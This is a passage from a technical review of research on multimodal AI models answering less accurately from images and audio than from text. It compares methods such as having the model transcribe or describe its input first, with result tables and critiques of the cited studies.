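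Another option is to choose training examples that need the recording. He and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on the questions that models could answer from silence, then used reinforcement learning on those they couldn't. The resulting model scored 78.2 percent on a 1,000-question version of MMAU. The original model scored 74.8 percent in Foo and colleagues' tests, which scored answers differently. A higher score on audio questions doesn't show that the gap between audio and text narrowed. Only weak evidence supports *XModBench*'s conjecture that documents mixing several modalities would reduce the imbalance.

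Reinforcement learning on typed questions alone more than halved Phi-4-MM's accuracy gap between spoken and typed questions. This is the clearest reduction in such a gap, and it complicates the idea that models have simply had too much text. A more direct test of whether training data causes the gap would be to train two identical models, one on questions that can be answered from their wording and the other on questions that need the image or recording, and then compare how much less accurate each is on images or sound than on text with the same content.

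## Having the model put what it perceives into words first

Retraining a model is expensive, but anyone can prompt an existing one to describe an image or recording before answering. The description also helps diagnose errors because, unlike one written by someone else, it draws only on the model and its input. If the model answers better from its description than from the original image or recording, it had the information but did not use it.

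The earlier formula for the gain from a description, $G = sv - pu$, makes this reasoning explicit. If a model writes down exactly what it picks up, the chance that the description contains the needed fact ($s$) equals the chance that the model picked it up ($p$), so

$$G = p\,(v - u),$$

and a gain means that the model uses words ($v$) better than it uses the image or sound ($u$). The weak point is the assumption that $s = p$. An instruction to transcribe may draw more out of an image than a question does, and part of the gain would then come from better perception.

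### Transcribing before answering

In *Omni×R*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, into pictures of text, synthetic speech, and videos that show the question one word at a time. They also collected 100 questions from educational YouTube videos on mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. Models either answered each question directly or first extracted the text and then answered from it. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in percent.

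| Questions | Form | Answered directly | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Typed | 77.5 | – |
| | Picture, options run together | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| | Picture, one option per line | 64.6 | 73.5 |
| | Speech | 56.6 | 69.9 |
| | Video | 36.3 | 48.6 |
| YouTube | Typed | 86 | – |
| | Picture | 78 | 79 |
| | Sound | 71 | 55 |
| | Video | 64 | 71 |

The paper's main table compares scores of 57.3 and 73.5 percent, a gain of 16 points, but the two scores come from different page layouts. With the same layout, transcribing first raised the score by 11.4 points on the crowded pictures, recovering a little over half of the loss, and by 8.9 points on the clearer ones, recovering about two thirds.

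For smaller models, part of the gain probably comes from writing out their reasoning more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 89 percent of typed questions, 54 percent of pictures and 23 percent of videos, although the prompt always asked for it. Once Flash has transcribed a picture, it has a typed question to answer. This can't explain much of the gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote out its reasoning more than 90 percent of the time for every type of input.

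Transcribing first can also reduce accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro videos fell from 53.1 to 25.0 percent, mainly because it failed to extract any text from nearly half of them. On the YouTube questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 16 points on sound and Flash lost 13. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise and redundancy in real material are the cause. However, some of this audio is synthetic too, because lecturers often say "solve the problem on the slide" without reading it out. The size of the loss is also uncertain because there were only 100 questions.

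### Separating recognition from reasoning

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles so simple that neither perception nor reasoning should be hard. A puzzle might state that Erin is friendly and that friendly people are purple, then ask which of four statements follows. The rules always came as text, but the fact about Erin could be written, spoken or shown as a diagram in which an arrow labelled "is" joins two words.

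Four open omni-modal models averaged 94.5 percent on puzzles when all the facts were text. Their average fell to 70.3 percent when the one useful fact came in one modality and irrelevant facts came in the other two. On puzzles that needed three facts at once, the models scored 73.2 percent when all three facts were diagrams but 52.0 percent when each came in a different modality, so a weakness with diagrams alone can't account for the loss.

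Two further tests on three of the models separated recognising the facts from reasoning about them. The models identified the facts almost perfectly when they didn't have to reason. Their accuracy also rose substantially when they first listed all the facts and then reasoned from the list in a separate step, though the paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models can recognise and can reason but have trouble doing both in one pass. But listing the facts also converts everything to text, which these models handle best, so the experiment doesn't show whether the separate step or the conversion raised accuracy.

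In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from secondary-school material, leaving out questions that a person could answer without the picture. In one condition, they gave the model the picture and the question and told it to describe everything relevant without answering. They then gave it only its description and the question. They call the improvement over answering from the picture the integration gap.

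The gap was positive for every open model in both subjects. The paper reports an average gap of 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology across 15 models, but its table lists 14, which average 8.1 and 6.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than one point in either subject. The gap was larger for questions that needed several steps of analysis (9.8 points) than for simple identification (5.1).

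Two passes give a model more computation, and writing a description may amount to extra reasoning. Kukreja and colleagues ran controls on the chemistry questions to check both explanations. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model | Picture | Own description only | Picture, with step-by-step reasoning | Picture and own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
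| InternVL3-78B | 62.4 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 72.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning recovered only part of the open models' gap, but it helped the closed models more than their own descriptions did. The researchers conclude that the open models lose information where vision and language meet. A simpler explanation is also possible. The model sees the question while it writes the description, so it can pick out the details that matter and begin to solve the problem, whatever its instructions. All three closed models gained exactly 0.8 points from descriptions and scored exactly 2.6 points lower with them than with step-by-step reasoning, which is odd because each score has a sampling error of about half a point.

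### The read–use gap

Pictures of text suit this kind of test because a model can write down everything in them exactly. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) used them to measure the read–use gap, which is how much better a model answers from its own correct transcript of an image than from the image itself.

The test has 300 questions about documents, 100 from each of three collections. Shi kept only the passages that contain the evidence, so the models didn't have to search for it. A program drew each passage with characters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the same picture to make them 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. Enlarging adds no detail, but it spreads each character over more image tokens. Each model answered from the original text, from the picture, and from its own transcript without the picture.

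A question counts as recognised if the correct answer appears word for word in a second transcript, which the model makes with a different prompt. For model $m$ and character height $r$, the gap is

$$G(m,r) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{transcript}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{image}},$$

with both accuracies computed on recognised questions only. The second transcript matters because judging recognition from the transcript that the model answers from would favour that transcript.

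For example, a picture might list four people, each with a password, a city and a pet. One line might read "The password of Kate Clark is maple" and another "The password of Tom Reed is river".

1. The model gets the picture and the question "What is the password of Kate Clark?" It answers "river".
2. In a new pass, the model gets only the picture and an instruction to copy out the text. Its transcript includes the line about Kate Clark and "maple".
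3. The model gets the transcript and the question, without the picture, and answers "maple".
4. The second transcript, made with the other prompt, also contains "maple", so the question counts as recognised.

This question is scored as correct from the transcript and wrong from the picture. Shi ran the same experiment on records of this kind, filled with random values that no model could know in advance. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.0 percent from the pictures and 98.4 percent from its own transcripts. About half of its wrong answers belonged to another person or another attribute, as in the example, and 29 percent were slight misspellings of the correct answer.

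The next table gives results for the real documents at 15 pixels. The interval is the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap.

| Model | Picture | Own transcript | Gap | Interval | Original text | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 41.4 | 52.7 | 11.3 | 3.2 to 19.4 | 57.0 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.4 | 60.3 | 13.9 | 6.2 to 21.5 | 64.6 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 66.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 to 16.6 | 70.8 | 84% |
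| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.5 | 73.5 | 14.0 | 8.7 to 19.3 | 74.6 | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.1 | 68.4 | 12.2 | 5.1 to 18.9 | 69.9 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.9 | 66.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 to 13.3 | 68.0 | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 63.8 | 69.8 | 6.0 | −0.5 to 13.1 | 74.9 | 66% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 69.9 | 68.4 | −1.5 | −8.2 to 5.6 | 80.6 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 3.6 | −2.4 to 10.7 | 81.0 | 93% |
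| Gemini 4 | 84.1 | 81.8 | −2.3 | −6.8 to 2.3 | 85.2 | 98% |

All six models that answer without writing out a long train of thought have a clear gap. The largest Qwen3-VL model recognises far more of the text than the smallest, but its gap is no smaller.

More image tokens narrow the gap. Among questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answers correctly from typed text, its recognition of the text in the image rose from 49 to 86 percent as the text size increased from 9 to 15 pixels, then levelled off. Its accuracy when answering from the image was 64 percent at 15 pixels and reached 81 percent only at 24 pixels, which takes 2.6 times as many image tokens. When it answered from its own transcript at 15 pixels, accuracy was 79 percent, using about 200 extra text tokens.

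GPT-6.1 has a small gap and Gemini 4 has none, but both results come from 90 questions. The interval for GPT-6.1 runs up to 10.7 points, so the test can't distinguish it from Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 4 is unlikely to have a gap above about two points on this material.

### Why written-out thinking closes the gap

The two open thinking models in the table, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have much smaller gaps than the other open models. Their reasoning usually copies text from the picture. In 87 percent of GLM-4.1V's reasoning traces and 88 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's, at least six consecutive words match the model's own transcript.

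Shi then stopped the models from thinking by starting each answer with an empty thought. This raised GLM-4.1V's gap from −1.5 to 11.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's from 6.0 to 13.1. To find out which part of the thinking helps, Shi replaced each model's thinking with an edited version of its trace and had the model answer immediately. The table shows percent accuracy on recognised questions.

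| What replaced the thinking | GLM-4.1V | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| The full trace | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Only the words copied from the picture | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| The same words without the answer | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Only the reasoning around them | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| The same reasoning without the answer | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Only the answer | 62.7 | 64.4 |

Traces help when they contain the answer and give almost no benefit when they don't. This is to be expected, because a model that has written the answer in its trace has already solved most of the problem. Two other results are more informative. When the models answered without thinking, from a transcript they had written before seeing the question, they recovered 71 and 65 percent of the benefit of the full trace. When Shi replaced the thinking with a single word or phrase, the models adopted it at least 90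 percent of the time if it was the correct answer, but only 23 and 37 percent of the time if it was a wrong answer from the same passage. They evidently check the proposed answer against the picture.

Extra tokens don't help by themselves. On 180 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9 percent from the picture alone and 57.8 percent when its answer began with its own transcript. It scored 51.7 percent when a row of dots of the same length replaced the transcript, and 45.6 percent with the transcript for a different question. Asking the model to reason freely before answering raised its score on recognised questions by about 3 points, which is within the margin of error, while transcribing first raised it by 7.6 points.

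### Which layers read the image

Shi measured where Qwen3-VL-8B takes in evidence by blocking attention from the question and answer to the evidence, one layer after another, and recording how much the correct answer's probability fell. The model drew on pictures between layers 14 and 30 of its 36, and on typed text between layers 12 and 28. The logit lens could decode the words drawn in a picture from its image tokens only from layer 24, and the decoded signal reached half its peak at layer 30. By then the model had already taken in 81 percent of what it would use from the picture for its answer. Typed text has no such delay because it enters the network as words.

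This timing may also explain why the gap persists in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the reading ends at layer 56 of 64 and the words appear at layer 60, so both stages happen later in a deeper network.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that timing is only part of the explanation. The share of reading that happens before the words appear is 61 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model and 81 percent in the 8-billion one, yet the 4-billion model has the larger gap. Back-patching should fix a delay, as it partly did in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, but here even the best of 22 combinations of layers lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The logit lens detects information only once it is in the form of an output word, so the model may be using the text in another form earlier.

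The same experiments bear on whether a model perceives more when it transcribes than when it answers. In this setup the picture comes before the question, and each token draws only on earlier tokens, so the picture's vectors are the same whatever the instruction. The answer's words could be read from those vectors equally well whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. The difference appeared at the position where the answer begins. There, the correct answer ranked among the five most likely words at some layer in 98 percent of the cases the model got right, but in only 68 percent of those it got wrong.

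### Pictures with little to transcribe

On real documents, the benefit of putting a page into words first depends on how sharp the page is and the kind of evidence it contains. Shi measured Qwen3-VL-8B's read–use gap on pages from MMLongBench-Doc, a collection of long documents with text, tables, charts and photos. A negative gap means the model did better with the page than with its own transcript.

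| Evidence | 144 dots per inch | 72 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.0 | 7.2 | 25.8 |
| Tables | −3.0 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Charts | −10.9 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Page layout | −13.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Pictures | −14.8 | −5.4 | −8.3 |

At the lowest resolution, transcribing raised accuracy by 25.8 points on text but lowered it by 8.3 points on pictures. The model was told to transcribe text, and a photo has little or none, so the transcript omits most of what the question is about. A prompt that asked for a description might work better, but its author would have to anticipate which details are needed to answer the question. On sharp pages, transcribing did not improve accuracy on text and lowered it on everything else.

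Shi also tested whether the read–use gap predicts which models benefit from words on whole documents, averaging 47 pages. Each model saw the document at low resolution and took a second look at two pages, either as images or as its own transcript. Across eight models, those with a larger gap in the first experiment tended to benefit more from words (rank correlation 0.86), as Shi had predicted in a registration made in advance. Another registered prediction, that words would beat images whenever the gap exceeded 3 points, was right for only three of seven models. The gap therefore ranks models well by how much they benefit from words but doesn't indicate whether a given model should transcribe. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the better choice depended on resolution, with words 6.9 points better than images at 48 dots per inch and 1.7 points worse at 144.

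### Keeping the original beside the description

An and colleagues' method, Omni-Catalyst, keeps the original input alongside the model's own description of it. In the two-pass version, the model describes the input separately. In the one-pass version, it sees the question and writes both the description and the answer in a single response.

The method's average gain of 7.29 appears to be in percentage points, since the tables report differences between accuracies. This average combines results from very different tests. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on OmniBench, 5.5 on WorldSense, and 18.3 and 0.1 on two tests of whether a model reports things that aren't in its input.

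The large gains probably come from the one-pass version. On OmniBench, Omni-Catalyst improved the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni by 5.8 and 5.2 points and the two sizes of Gemma 4 by 11.2 and 13.4. A separate table shows the two-pass version's results on the same benchmark, in percent, averaged over the two sizes of each model.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and recording | 45.2 | 24.3 |
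| Own description replaces the recording | 42.6 | 29.7 |
| Own description added to the recording | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Own description replaces the image | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| Own description added to the image | 40.2 | 23.8 |
| Correct description added to the recording | 53.1 | 40.8 |

Models were usually more accurate when they kept the original image or recording than when a description replaced it, but Gemma did better without its recording. Describing the image lowered accuracy whether or not the image was kept. The last row shows how much better the models could do with accurate descriptions of the sound, so errors in their own descriptions limit the method.

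Gemma's gains may come partly from the description repairing a problem with the prompt or the answer format. Its starting scores, 21.4 percent for the smaller version and 27.1 for the larger, are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Piao and colleagues measured 38.4 percent for the larger version on the same benchmark without any such method, only slightly below the 40.5 percent it reached with Omni-Catalyst.

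Other experiments disagree about whether it helps to keep the original image or recording alongside the text. In the DISSECT controls, open models given the picture and their own description scored at most 1.3 points higher than with the picture alone, and far lower than with the description alone. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, adding its own transcript to the picture raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 53.9 to 61.1 percent, and in a related test accuracy with the transcript was about the same with or without the picture. In the logic puzzles, adding a diagram and a recording of the same fact to the text lowered accuracy by more than 11 points for two models and changed it by less than one point for the other two. No two of these studies used both the same models and the same questions, so differences in either could explain the disagreement.

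### Token-level modality alignment

An and colleagues explain the benefit of descriptions with a measure they call token-level modality alignment. It compares each input token with the tokens of the model's response in the last layer:

$$s_j = \max_k \cos\!\left(h^{\text{input}}_j,\; h^{\text{response}}_k\right).$$

An image or audio token's score is its highest similarity to any token of the response. For example, if an audio token's similarities to three response tokens are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, its score is 0.4. Keeping a score for every token, instead of one average per recording, lets researchers see which parts of the input resemble the response.

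Text tokens generally scored higher than image and audio tokens. To test whether the score matters, the team split each input's image and audio tokens into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups and erased one group at a time. Erasing the high-scoring group damaged the models' answers most, but the models could still describe the input about as well as before. The team concludes that the information stays in the model but doesn't reach the answer.

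The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak, because a description counted as correct if it contained even one key element of the true one, so it could lose most of its detail and still pass. The measure also favours text by design, since the response is text. Even irrelevant sentences scored high, and the researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove a token is relevant.

Adding descriptions made the models rely more evenly on their inputs. On the three-way conflict test by Yan and colleagues, four models' average preference for sound rose from 23.5 to 30.7 percent, and their preference for images fell from 56.9 to 48.4 percent, when they also received their own description of the sound. Letting the models answer a second time without a description barely changed the balance.

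### What the extra words cost

*VLMs Read Aloud* includes a method, ALOUD, that uses transcription to answer questions about long documents cheaply. Some developers render long texts as pictures with tiny type, because an image token can then hold several words. At high compression the model can't read the type, and transcribing every page costs more than reading the original text. ALOUD therefore transcribes only a few pages:

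- The model looks at all the compressed pages at once, and a small classifier uses its attention to pick the three or four most relevant pages.
- A program enlarges those pages until the characters are about 15 pixels tall, and the model transcribes them.
- The method cuts the transcript into passages of about 100 words and keeps the best matches for the question, up to a fixed budget.
- The model answers from those passages alone.

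Asked one question about a nine-page document of 4,452 tokens, the model answered "English" from the compressed pages. ALOUD chose three pages, transcribed them into 12 passages and kept three of them, totaling 513 tokens. Given those three passages, the same model correctly answered "Irish". The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's percent accuracy on 600 questions. With the full original text, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 58.5 percent.

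| Compression | Compressed pages | ALOUD | Keyword search in the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 27.7 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| 10 times | 18.3 | 39.3 | 52.8 |
| 15 times | 16.5 | 28.3 | 49.7 |

Searching the original text, if it is still available, works better at every compression level. Gemini 4, which has no read–use gap, also improved from 75.7 to 82.3 percent at tenfold compression when it was given the smaller model's transcribed passages. On 60 of the questions, it scored 79.3 percent with its own zoom tool, using about 6,700 tokens per question, and 81.7 percent with the transcribed passages, using about 2,000, not counting the smaller model's work.

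Transcribing first adds tokens, delay and errors that carry forward. ALOUD generates between 1,350 and 2,080 tokens of transcript for each question. Including everything the model reads, it uses about 5,300 tokens at fivefold compression, compared with 8,850 for the original text. Transcribing one page at a time took 7 to 12 seconds on one graphics processor. Transcribing strips of the pages all at once took about 2 seconds. Writing the answer took 0.2 seconds.

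A transcription error carries over into the answer because the model no longer has access to the page. At fivefold compression, transcripts of the chosen pages were at least 90 percent similar to the original text, but at fifteenfold compression they were only 36 to 56 percent similar. The advantage of text over images of the same passages fell from 10.8 to 4.8 points.

The read–use results for Qwen3-VL-8B imply that answering from a transcript can hurt on some questions. The model gained 10.7 points on the 84 percent of questions it recognised, but only 7.7 points over all questions, so it must have lost about 8 points on the other 16 percent. The same calculation gives a loss of 3 to 8 points on unrecognised questions for all six models that answer without thinking.
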